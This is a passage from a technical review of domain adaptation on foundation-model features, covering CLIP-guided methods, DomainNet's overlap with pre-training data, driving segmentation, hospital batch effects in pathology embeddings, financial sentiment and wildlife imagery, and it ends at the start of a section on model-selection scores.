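The paper argues that bringing both domains closer to CLIP's predictions aligns them with each other. But the ResNet learns CLIP's prediction for each image separately, so if CLIP predicts more trucks in the target than in the source, the ResNet should too. The method therefore doesn't force the two domains to have the same distribution, so the lower bound on error under label shift doesn't apply to it. Zhu's team acknowledges that the method resembles knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs.

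The method of Westfechtel and colleagues, strong-weak guidance (SWG), does include standard feature alignment. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder in four steps:

1. Zero-shot CLIP predicts a class for every source and target image.
2. SWG copies the target images with the most confident predictions into the source data, with those predictions as labels.
3. It sharpens the predictions until the average top probability is 0.9. For example, a temperature of 0.5 turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).
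4. It trains the network on the expanded source data, the sharpened predictions for all images, and CDAN's adversarial loss.

*Closing the Confusion Loop* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CGA, a method that uses no source images during adaptation. CGA starts with a ResNet trained on the source domain and finds which target classes the ResNet confuses. It then gives CLIP prompts such as "a truck that looks like a bus" and trains the two models on their combined predictions. A contrastive loss aligns two versions of each target image's features, one built around CLIP's predictions and the other around the ResNet's, so CGA aligns two models within the target domain.

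### Scores beside zero-shot CLIP

The table shows average accuracy (%) on Office-Home. The scores for DAPL, PGA and cluster-preserving prompts are from Vuong's paper, and the others are from each method's own paper. The final model in CLIP-Div and CGA is a ResNet-50, regardless of which CLIP encoder guided training.

| Method | CLIP image encoder | Zero-shot CLIP | After adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
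| DAPL | ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 1.3 |
| PGA | ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 1.9 |
| Cluster-preserving prompts | ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 2.4 |
| CLIP-Div | ResNet-50 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 7.8 |
| CLIP-Div | ViT-B/16 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 4.0 |
| CLIP-Div | ViT-L/14 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 3.0 |
| SWG, one run | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 79.7 | 4.4 |
| SWG, one run | ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 5.5 |
| CGA | ViT-B/16 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 5.5 |

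Every method improved on its own zero-shot baseline. CLIP-Div gained the most with ResNet-50, but it had the weakest baseline, and its final score is below the best zero-shot score Westfechtel's team got from the same encoder.

CLIP-Div's gain shrank from 7.8 points to 3.0 as the encoder improved, but the method removed 20% to 23% of the zero-shot errors with each encoder. SWG gained more with the stronger encoder. On this benchmark, there is therefore no general sign that adaptation stops helping as CLIP gets better.

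Source data helped much more on Office-31. With ViT-B/16, CLIP-Div reached 90.8%, compared with 77.7% for zero-shot CLIP. But SDAT, which does not use CLIP, is listed at 91.4%, so CLIP-based methods don't outperform earlier methods on every dataset.

The evidence for VisDA and DomainNet is less complete because several papers leave zero-shot CLIP out of their main comparisons. To help fill the gap, the next table includes a DomainNet score for OpenCLIP from *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024). OpenCLIP is an open model with the same design as CLIP, trained on a different set of 400 million captioned images.

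| Method | VisDA, CLIP ResNet-101 | VisDA, CLIP ViT-B/16 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | – | – | 50.5 |
| Zero-shot OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | – | – | 59.5 |
| DAPL | 86.9 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| PGA | – | – | 55.4 |
| Cluster-preserving prompts | – | – | 55.8 |
| CLIP-Div | 80.8 | 87.8 | 54.6 (ViT-B/16) |
| SWG, two runs | 90.2 | slightly below 91.7 | 66.1 (ViT-B/16) |
| CGA | – | 92.2 | – |

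On DomainNet, DAPL, PGA and cluster-preserving prompts pooled the five source styles, and their scores are directly comparable with the zero-shot score of 50.5%. They improved on it by 1.5, 4.9 and 5.3 points, respectively. CLIP-Div and SWG used one source style at a time.

CLIP-Div scored 54.6% on DomainNet, 24.3 points above earlier methods. That lead seems to come entirely from CLIP, because zero-shot OpenCLIP with an encoder of the same size scored about 5 points higher than CLIP-Div. On infographics, CLIP-Div scored 34.5%, while even the weaker zero-shot model in Vuong's paper scored 42.0%. A compact ResNet-50 that recovers most of a large model's accuracy can still be useful, but this is a benefit of distillation.

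On VisDA, Wang and colleagues report 87.7% for CLIP with their refined prompts before the main adaptation step. CGA's final 92.2% is 4.5 points higher and close to COSMO's 92.0%. CGA also beats most of the CLIP-based methods in its own table that keep the source data. But those methods used CLIP's ResNet encoder and CGA used ViT-B/16, so the lead doesn't show that discarding the source images is better.

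### Where the gains come from

Changing CLIP's image encoder affects results more than most of the adaptation steps do. On Office-Home, replacing ResNet-50 with a vision transformer raised DAPL's score by 9.5 points, CLIP-Div's by 9.6 and SWG's by 9.4.

Vuong's paper has the clearest breakdown of the remaining gain. It uses ResNet-50 on Office-Home, with three styles as labelled sources. The averages below are over the four possible targets.

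| Training | Average accuracy | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.4 | |
| Prompts trained on source labels only | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| Target prompt trained on improved pseudo-labels | 78.1 | 2.9 |
| The same with the cluster term | 78.9 | 0.7 |

About half of the gain came from the source labels, without any target images. Most of the rest came from better pseudo-labels, and the cluster term added less than a point.

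The older prompt methods also did little or no better than the source-only baseline. In the same setting, PGA scored 75.5% in the main results and 76.3% in a separate analysis, only 0.3 to 1.1 points above the source-only prompts. With the three sources pooled, DAPL scored 72.8%, which beat zero-shot CLIP but not the 73.5% from prompts trained on the same source labels without target images. Vuong's experiments don't include PGA without its gradient alignment, so they don't measure how much the alignment contributed.

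The cluster term can sharply reduce accuracy when the pseudo-labels are poor. Adding it to a target prompt trained on plain zero-shot labels raised accuracy on product photographs from 53.5% to 80.4% but lowered it on art from 47.6% to 7.9%. The term only pulls text features toward the centre of some cluster, and the pseudo-labels have to determine which one. DANN has a similar problem with crossed classes.

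CLIP-Div's gains on Office-Home come mostly from imitating CLIP. A ResNet-50 trained only on source data scored 62.7%. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the guide, adding the absolute divergence raised this to 81.1%, the relative divergence to 82.5% and the pseudo-labels to 83.5%. CLIP scored 79.5%, so 16.8 of the 20.8 points gained only brought the ResNet-50 level with CLIP.

Zhu's team also tested a version that had no access to source images during adaptation. It scored 82.3%, 1.2 points below the full method, so comparing source images with target images can't account for much of the gain.

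CGA's contrastive loss contributed more. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on Office-31, 3.2 on Office-Home and 0.9 on VisDA. These gains are useful, but they come from aligning two models' views of the target images, so they provide no evidence about whether aligning domains helps.

SWG is the only one of these methods that uses a standard alignment loss, CDAN, and none of its experiments removes only that loss. Even the versions with only one kind of guidance include it. The closest test replaces CDAN with SENTRY, which has no adversarial loss. Accuracy barely changed with ResNet-50, from 78.5% to 78.2%, but fell from 89.7% to 85.7% with ViT-B/16. Alignment may therefore help with the transformer, but SENTRY differs from CDAN in too many ways to be sure.

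Another of Westfechtel's experiments suggests that preserving CLIP's features matters. Giving each domain its own batch normalisation, which starts the two domains with the same mean and variance for each feature, left ResNet-50's accuracy unchanged at 78.5%. Accuracy rose to 79.7% when the team used formulas to adjust these layers so that they initially computed the same features as the pretrained network.

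SWG's final accuracy also depended on the quality of the zero-shot predictions, though adaptation made up for some of the difference. Better prompts and image resizing raised zero-shot accuracy by 5.0 points with ResNet-50 and 3.8 with ViT-B/16, but raised SWG's final accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.0. Using DAPL's learned prompts to produce the predictions added another 4.0 and 2.5 points to the two-run version, but slightly lowered accuracy on VisDA with ResNet-101.

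Some of these gains may also reflect tuning on target labels, as in the older literature. Zhu's team set its loss weights after comparing target accuracy on Office-Home, and Westfechtel's team chose the number of copied target images the same way. Such tuning favours the adaptation methods, because zero-shot CLIP has no training settings to tune.

None of these papers provides all four baselines for a method that aligns source and target features. The most useful missing experiment is SWG without CDAN's loss, with the same encoder, guidance and tuning. Until someone runs it, the reported gains are good evidence that source labels, pseudo-labels and distillation help, but weak evidence that feature alignment helps on top of CLIP.

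### Examples that CLIP already understands

Teterwak and colleagues asked whether recent progress in domain generalization comes from better methods or better pre-training. They fine-tuned OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 on the source domains of five DomainBed datasets, without target data. They then tested whether the model's features before fine-tuning predicted which target images it would classify correctly afterward.

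They first measured how closely each target image resembled its nearest neighbour in the pre-training data, but this resemblance predicted accuracy only weakly. The cosine similarity between an image and the text for its true class, measured before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. They call their explanation the Alignment Hypothesis, where "alignment" means this image-text fit, not the matching of source and target domains. The hypothesis is that performance after fine-tuning is high if, and only if, the fit is high.

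The team discarded test images that scored below 0.15, many of which were mislabelled, and those that scored above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. It classed the rest as either well learned in pre-training (above 0.21) or poorly learned (below 0.21). The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the five datasets.

| Method | Well-learned images | Poorly learned images | Full test sets |
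|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot OpenCLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL between source domains | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Also trained on target labels | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CORAL and ERM nearly tied, much as they had in the original DomainBed experiments. But both scored about 6 points below the model they started from, which comparing them only with each other would not reveal. CLIPood and MIRO, which keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, beat zero-shot OpenCLIP on both groups of images.

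Whether training on source labels improves on zero-shot CLIP depends on the dataset. On Terra Incognita's camera-trap photographs, zero-shot OpenCLIP reached 33.2% accuracy, while ERM reached 39.0% and CORAL 39.6%. Source labels helped there because CLIP had learned less about the task in pretraining. A model also trained on target labels reached 92.4%, so ERM and CORAL missed most of the possible improvement.

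The scores support the claim that fine-tuning works best on images CLIP learned well in pretraining, but not the stronger claim that it works only on those images. MIRO with weight averaging reached 87.8% on the poorly learned images in PACS. On the poorly learned images in Terra Incognita, it raised accuracy from 4.5% to 24.9%, so it must have learned something from the source data.

Poorly learned images are also harder in general. They tend to show smaller objects, and even a model trained on target labels was 15.2 points less accurate on them than on well-learned images. CLIPood's gap was 27.6 points, so more than half of it might reflect difficulty that target labels wouldn't remove. The team also chose the threshold of 0.21 after seeing where accuracy began to rise, which makes the contrast look somewhat sharper.

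These methods were trained without target images, so the study doesn't show whether UDA would help on the poorly learned examples. Reporting UDA results separately for the two groups would show whether adaptation helps CLIP learn something new or mainly helps it use what it has already learned.

### What DomainNet measures now

DomainNet was designed to test transfer to an unfamiliar style, but CLIP's training data probably included most of its styles, since five of the six came from image search engines and CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web. Teterwak's team found that most of DomainNet's clipart falls in the well-learned group and suggests that this is because clipart is common online. The team also cites research showing that domain generalization results depend substantially on whether the pre-training data included the test domains.

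The pre-training data might overlap with the target data by containing the same images, other images in the same style, or images in that style with captions that name the class. The last case matters most for UDA because a clipart clock captioned "clock" is in effect a labelled target example, even if the image isn't in DomainNet.

The pattern of scores fits this explanation. For each target style, the table compares SWG with PMTrans, a transformer method that doesn't use CLIP. The zero-shot scores come from Vuong's paper, and all figures are percentages.

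| Target style | Zero-shot CLIP | PMTrans | SWG, two runs | SWG's lead over PMTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 61.3 | 67.9 | 79.8 | 11.9 |
| Infographics | 42.0 | 30.7 | 57.5 | 26.8 |
| Paintings | 56.1 | 59.1 | 73.7 | 14.6 |
| Quick drawings | 10.3 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 2.4 |
| Photographs | 79.3 | 72.8 | 84.9 | 12.1 |
| Sketches | 54.1 | 56.9 | 71.5 | 14.6 |

CLIP helped least on quick drawings, the only style whose images did not come from image search. Zero-shot CLIP scored below DANN's 13.2% on them but beat DANN on every other style.

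The choice of source also matters much less with CLIP. When clipart was the target, PMTrans scored 74.1% with photographs as the source but only 54.6% with quick drawings. SWG, which uses CLIP, scored 81.2% and 76.3%. Its score dropped by only 4.9 points even though quick drawings should be of little help, which suggests that much of its accuracy on clipart came from pre-training.

For someone who needs to classify clipart, this overlap is an advantage, and zero-shot CLIP's accuracy is a fair guide to what they can expect. The same score is misleading as evidence that a method can adapt to a setting CLIP has never encountered, because five of DomainNet's styles now mostly measure how well a method preserves and uses CLIP's existing knowledge. Quick drawings are closer to a test of an unfamiliar domain, but they are crude and contain little detail, so low scores on them may partly reflect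 how hard they are to recognise.

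## Alignment on foundation-model features in driving, medicine, wildlife and text

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tested adaptation methods on foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks), using street scenes, tissue slides, camera-trap photographs and financial news. Only some of these tests are relevant to feature alignment. The driving methods mainly use self-training, one pathology study removes hospital effects from features after the model has produced them, and the main wildlife method suppresses chosen information such as the time of day. DANN, CORAL and MMD are used only in the text study and as baselines in the wildlife study.

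### Driving scenes

Driving models usually label every pixel of an image, and researchers score them by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true labels assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If a model marks 100 pixels as bicycle, the real bicycle covers 80 and the two overlap on 60, the union is 120 and the score is 0.5. The mIoU, usually written as a percentage, is the average over classes, so bicycles count as much as road.

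Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested parts of a typical method by adapting a mid-sized DINOv2 network from video-game images to real streets. Training on the game images alone gave 62.9 mIoU. Pseudo-labels from a teacher network raised this to 72.8, and masking parts of the target images raised it to 77.1. Adding a feature-distance loss, which keeps the network's features close to those of a frozen pretrained network, lowered it to 75.1. This loss never compares source images with target images, so the gains are evidence about self-training rather than feature alignment.

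The benefit of adaptation depended on the size of both the network and the shift. When the source and target were both real street photographs, adaptation added 3.4 points for the mid-sized network but only 0.4 for a larger one. The larger network still gained 10.3 points when the source was game images and the target was real street photographs.

*What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) then varied the labelled source data. The target was Cityscapes, a set of real city scenes. All models shared the same architecture and used the larger DINOv2 network, and the adaptation method was a successor that also combines pseudo-labels, masking and a feature-distance loss.

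| Labelled source data | Source-only mIoU | UDA mIoU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 (one video game) | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and SynScapes (synthetic) | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn (synthetic) | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |
| BDD (real) | 77.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| BDD, Vistas and ACDC (real) | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adaptation added 8.0 points when the source data came from one game, but only 1.8 with the best synthetic mix. With diverse real data, it lowered the score by 0.3 points, which is best read as no effect because the table has no error bars. Part of the decline in gains comes from having less room to improve, since a model trained on all the Cityscapes labels reaches about 85. But adaptation also closed a smaller share of the gap to that model, 34% with the best synthetic mix compared with 61% with one game.

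Adaptation also made the choice of source data matter less. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the source-only score by 3.8 points and the adapted score by 0.7. A developer who can't tell in advance which synthetic data resemble the target might value this reduced sensitivity more than the average gain.

The team also labelled 186 of the Cityscapes training images, a sixteenth of the set. The source-only model, trained on the best synthetic mix and then on these labels, scored 83.0. Adapting the model before training on the labels, then self-training on the remaining images, raised the score to 85.1, the same as with all the labels. With diverse real source data, the scores were 83.5 without adaptation and 84.7 with it, the latter again matching full labelling. Adaptation therefore added 2.1 and 1.2 points even when some target labels were available. However, the 186 labels alone raised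 the synthetic source-only model by 3.3 points, more than the 1.8 that adaptation added without labels. Englert and colleagues doubt that such gains justify the extra complexity in mainstream driving, and see adaptation as a fallback for large shifts where target labels are unavailable.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology foundation models learn from large collections of tissue slides, mostly without labels. They turn each patch of a slide into an embedding, a vector of features on which developers train small classifiers. The pre-training slides come from many hospitals, which might make the embeddings insensitive to differences in staining and scanning.

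Histopathological foundation models do not eliminate batch effects. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to identify the hospital from the embeddings of nine models. The classifiers were almost perfect at telling two Dutch hospitals apart, and with most models they were over 90% accurate on slides from five sources. After stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every image to a common standard, accuracy for most models was still above 97% on the two hospitals and above 80% on the five sources.

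This matters when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. The team trained tumour classifiers on slides from the two Dutch hospitals and varied how many of the tumour patches came from each. With an even split, accuracy was above 90%. When all the tumour patches in training came from one hospital and all the normal ones from the other, and the test set reversed this, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The reversal is a deliberately harsh test, but accuracy had already dropped significantly when tumour patches made up 83% of one hospital's training patches and 17% of the other's.

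de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index that needs no such classifier. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest patches in feature space, then divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, the index is 0.75. Only one of ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. With another model, Phikon-v2, a linear classifier identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because staining is visible in every patch, whereas some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer.

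Kömen's group later released PathoROB, a benchmark for this problem. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres in three datasets, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), which uses it to evaluate ten fine-tuned models. PathoROB's version of the index compares neighbours with the same biology from a different hospital to neighbours with different biology from the same hospital. It ignores neighbours that match on both, since they are uninformative.

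Newer pathology models still carry hospital signatures. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 pathology models on PathoROB's lymph-node data. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. DINOv2, trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.91, so specialised pre-training had not made the hospital harder to identify. The paper also found that only 10% to 46% of the patches contributed to PathoROB's robustness index, because the others had no informative neighbours nearby. Its replacement for the index compares distances for every patch, and models that did better on this measure lost less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were correlated.

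A classifier can perform well even when its features reveal which hospital an image came from. The same 20 models all separated tumour from normal tissue with balanced accuracies between 0.93 and 0.99. Similarly, contrastive features transferred well on DomainNet even though the image styles remained easy to tell apart. The hospital signature becomes harmful when a classifier can fit the training labels more easily from it than from the tissue.

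### Removing hospital effects with ComBat

ComBat is a statistical correction that biologists developed for gene-expression data. It estimates how much each feature's values are shifted and scaled at each hospital, then reverses both effects. If a feature averages 2 at one hospital and 5 at another because of their scanners, ComBat removes the difference of 3. It is closely related to alignment because it brings the two hospitals' means and variances together. But it adjusts embeddings that have already been computed and trains no network, so we can't infer from its results how DANN or CORAL would perform.

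Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested it with six pathology models on four datasets, each with two hospitals and two diagnoses. They used two ways of combining patch embeddings into a prediction for a whole slide, for a total of 48 configurations. They also varied the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides, measured by Cramér's V, which is 0 when both hospitals have the same mix of diagnoses and 1 when each hospital supplies only one diagnosis. The test slides always had a V of 0.

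Their score, AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. If accuracy is 90%, 88%, 84%, 76% and 60% at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the AUCC is 80.75. A model can therefore score well by being accurate overall, by losing little accuracy as the correlation grows, or both.

ComBat lowered AUCC in 34 of the 48 configurations, with an average change of −0.63 points. The average of the published changes varied by dataset.

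| Dataset | Slides | Average change in AUCC | Configurations improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4SKIN (skin) | 626 | −0.9 | 2 of 12 |
| CAMELYON16 (lymph nodes) | 399 | +1.6 | 9 of 12 |
| TCGA-BRCA (breast) | 204 | −2.3 | 1 of 12 |
| TCGA-NSCLC (lung) | 266 | −0.9 | 2 of 12 |

The largest losses were on TCGA-BRCA, with CONCH and KEEP, the two models that had been the most robust there. Both were trained on images paired with text. They scored between 85.7 and 90.5 before correction and lost 4.0 to 8.5 points, while the other four models lost 0.8 points on average. ComBat seems to have removed useful information from features that needed little correction. However, TCGA-BRCA has only 39 slides of the rarer cancer type, so its results are probably the least certain.

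One possible cause is that the correction can't separate the effect of the hospital from that of the disease when the two coincide. Suppose the disease raises a feature by 4 and the second hospital's scanner raises it by 1. If the second hospital's slides are all diseased and the first hospital's are all healthy, the hospitals' averages differ by 5, and removing the whole difference also removes the disease signal. AUCC combines all levels of correlation, so it doesn't show whether ComBat hurt performance mainly at the high ones.

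The choice of pathology model mattered far more. With the simpler way of combining patches and no correction, average AUCC ranged from 67.3 for KAIKO to 85.0 for CONCH.

A more direct form of alignment uses matched acquisitions, which are images of the same tissue captured with different stains or scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on them made pathology models more robust and more accurate on downstream tasks. Matched pairs avoid two of DANN's main problems because both images show the same tissue. Training can't pair tumour patches with normal ones, and the class frequencies are equal by construction, but collecting the pairs requires restaining or rescanning slides.

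### Sentiment in financial news

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) tested alignment losses directly on text in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*. They kept several language models frozen and trained a small network on their embeddings to classify text as positive or negative. The labelled source data were about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews. The targets were 872 sentences from movie reviews (SST-2) and 93 sentences of financial news (Financial PhraseBank).

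The team compared DANN, MMD and a supervised contrastive loss. The contrastive loss pulls together source examples with the same label and uses no target data, so it is not an alignment method. The table gives macro F1 on the financial sentences. Qwen3 is a family of general-purpose embedding models, tested here at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. FinBERT is a much smaller model with extra pre-training on financial text.

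| Added loss | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |

DANN lowered FinBERT's score by 0.106, while DANN and MMD together more than doubled the smallest Qwen3 model's score. According to the team, alignment helps when the frozen model represents the target domain poorly, but can erase the specialised structure of a model that already represents it well.

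This is plausible, and it resembles what happened to CONCH and KEEP under ComBat, but the evidence is thin. On 93 sentences, FinBERT's drop in score corresponds to roughly ten more mistakes, or about two standard errors before counting variation between training runs. The FinBERT and smaller Qwen3 results come from a single run each, while the 8B scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.118. MMD also aligns features but slightly raised FinBERT's score, so the results count against DANN more than against alignment in general. Class frequencies may also have contributed, since 61% of the financial sentences were positive, compared with about half of the source reviews.

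The large gain for the smallest model also started from a very weak baseline. A classifier that called every financial sentence positive would score about 0.38. The unadapted 0.6B model did worse than that, and DANN alone barely matched it. The 8B model stayed close to 0.38 with every loss, although it reached 0.944 when adapted first to movie reviews and then to financial news with all three losses. Something in the shorter training procedure evidently failed, and alignment may have fixed a problem that better ordinary training would have avoided.

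On the movie reviews, no alignment loss improved any model's result by more than 0.003. According to the paper's text, all results for each model are within 0.006 of each other, but its table shows larger differences, including drops of 0.018 for DANN and 0.020 for MMD with the 4B model. Even these differences are small for a sample of 872 sentences.

Tran and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They kept the loss weights fixed for all models, and they drew the unlabelled target examples from the same sentences they later used for testing. They present their rule for matching the method to the model as a guideline to test on larger benchmarks.

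### Wildlife and satellite images

FINO (fine-tuning with no labels) adapts an image model using metadata, the information that cameras and laboratories record alongside each image. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) start from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and continue its self-supervised student-teacher training on unlabelled source images. They then freeze the network and train a small classifier on the source labels.

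For metadata with separate values, such as the year, FINO keeps a prototype for each value, a running average of the teacher's features for images with that value. If $\phi(x)$ is the image's feature vector, $p_m$ is the prototype for its own metadata value and both have length 1, the loss is

$$L_{\text{meta}}(x)=-\log\frac{\exp(\phi(x)^\top p_m/\tau)}{\sum_n\exp(\phi(x)^\top p_n/\tau)}$$

This has the same form as CLIP's zero-shot formula, with prototypes in place of captions. For continuous metadata, such as time of day, a small network predicts the value, and the loss is its squared error.

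The developer decides whether to encourage or suppress each field. The network learns features that make an encouraged field's value easy to predict, while FINO reverses the gradient for a suppressed field, as DANN does. Suppose there are only two years, and an image has a similarity of 0.50 to its own year's prototype and 0.45 to the other year's. With FINO's temperature of 0.023, the loss is about 0.11. Suppressing the year brings the two similarities closer together, which raises the loss towards 0.69, its value when both years are predicted to be equally likely.

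FINO has an adversarial component, but it removes one chosen kind of variation instead of the whole difference between source and target, and it uses no target images. On FMoW, it encourages features to encode information about the geographic subregion and suppresses information about the year. On iWildCam, it only suppresses information about the time of day.

The same experiments include DANN and CORAL, which used unlabelled test images and fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy in the worst region for FMoW, with standard deviations across complete runs where the paper reports them.

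| Training, all from DINOv3 | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on source labels | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| DANN | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Group DRO | 26.1 | 46.4 |
| Frozen network, small classifier | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Self-supervised adaptation | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| FINO | 52.9 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.8) |

On FMoW, DANN beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.7 points and CORAL by 5.4, whereas both had roughly tied with ERM in the original WILDS experiments. But fine-tuning was a poor baseline, scoring 4.5 points below a small classifier on the frozen pretrained network. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the source groups with the highest loss and does not align features, gained as much as DANN. Much of DANN's gain may therefore come from limiting the damage that fine-tuning does to pretrained features.

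On iWildCam, DANN and CORAL scored 4.9 points below fine-tuning and 12.9 points below the frozen pretrained network. A fair comparison therefore has to include the frozen network, as with CLIP.

FINO had the best score on both datasets, but it is hard to say how much suppression contributed. On iWildCam, where suppression is its only use of metadata, it scored 2.9 points above self-supervised adaptation. But that baseline used a different regulariser, and on microscope images changing the regulariser alone added 1.1 points. Encouraging all four metadata fields on iWildCam, with no suppression, scored 52.7, almost the same as FINO's 52.9. On FMoW, encouraging all 13 fields scored only 48.4, so it mattered there which fields were used and whether each was encouraged or suppressed. The team made these choices using labelled validation data from shifted domains, which some developers won't have.

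A microscopy dataset in the same paper shows why suppressing a domain can be risky. Laboratories prepare cells in batches called plates, and differences between plates are a standard example of technical noise. Gardès and colleagues found that knowing the plate removed 99.9% of the uncertainty about the cell type and 65% of the uncertainty about the antibody, which determines which protein the image shows. A network that can't recognise the plate therefore has to discard much of the information about both. Suppressing plate information lowered the score by 0.51 points, and encouraging it raised the score by 0.31. Both changes are smaller than the 0.7-point standard deviation between runs, so the dependence of cell type and antibody on the plate is stronger evidence. It takes only minutes to compute from the metadata, before any training.

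### Where alignment still added something

Standard source-target alignment produced clear gains in two of these settings, FMoW and financial news with the two smaller Qwen3 models. On FMoW, training on source labels had damaged good features. On financial news, the general-purpose models had transferred poorly from product reviews. These were obvious weaknesses for alignment to correct, and there was no such weakness on movie reviews.

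Even in those cases, a better starting model helped more than alignment. FinBERT with no adaptation scored 0.902 on the financial sentences, compared with 0.728 for the best aligned Qwen3 model. On FMoW, self-supervised adaptation without alignment or metadata beat DANN by 2.2 points. The case for alignment is therefore strongest when no pretrained model already covers the target well and the developer can't easily adapt one.

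The differences between the domains also need to carry little information about the label. Stain and scanner differences meet this condition when each hospital has a similar mix of diagnoses, but not when one hospital supplies most of the tumours. Matched acquisitions meet it by design. In the driving results, unlabelled target images added almost nothing once the labelled street scenes were diverse enough. These results come from self-training, so they bear on alignment only indirectly, but they suggest that the diversity of the source data is worth checking too.

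## Choosing a robustness strategy for deployment

In the WILDS experiments, neither source accuracy nor the training losses would have revealed most of the accuracy DANN lost at the new hospital. Before deploying an aligned model, a developer therefore has to estimate its target accuracy from unlabelled data or pay for some target labels.

### Scores that need no target labels

The simplest way to choose between trained models without target labels is to take the one with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. Other scores also use the target images.

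Entropy measures how uncertain a model's prediction is. For class probabilities $p_k$, it is $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, which is 0.33 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.67 for (0.6, 0.4). The developer averages it over the target images and picks the model with the lowest average. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) points out that this method fails when a model is confident and wrong, for example when it puts every image in the same class.

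Information maximisation tries to fix this by also rewarding diverse predictions, as *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) explains. With $\bar p$ for the average prediction over $n$ target images, a common form of the score is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

and higher is better. The score favours models that use all classes equally often, which is a problem if the classes are not equally common. In this hypothetical example, 5% of the target patches contain tumour and all three models are completely certain of every prediction.

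| Model | Average entropy | Information maximisation | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every patch normal | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Labels every patch correctly | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Finds all tumours but labels half of all patches as tumour | 0 | 0.69 | 55% |

Entropy can't distinguish between the three models, and information maximisation ranks the worst one highest. Exact feature matching with a balanced source pushes a model towards the same mistake as that worst model, so a developer who selects models by information maximisation could choose one with the failure they most need to catch.

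Importance-weighted validation uses the source labels but gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Suppose 80% of the source validation patches are pale, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are dark, with an error rate of 25%. The plain error rate is 9%. If 80% of target patches are dark, each dark patch gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each pale patch gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.25 = 21%. This estimate is right only if dark patches are equally hard to classify at both hospitals, and the method can't account for target patches that resemble nothing in the source.

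Deep embedded validation, a 2019 method, computes the weights from the network's features and adds a correction to reduce the variance. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* presents it as an unbiased estimate with bounded variance. Musgrave and colleagues found that its scores could approach infinity in practice, so they proposed a version with normalised weights.

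Circular validation adapts a model from source to target, uses it to pseudo-label the target data, then adapts a second model from target back to source. The score is the second model's accuracy on the source data, measured against the true labels. This method requires training every candidate twice.

### How much accuracy the scores lose

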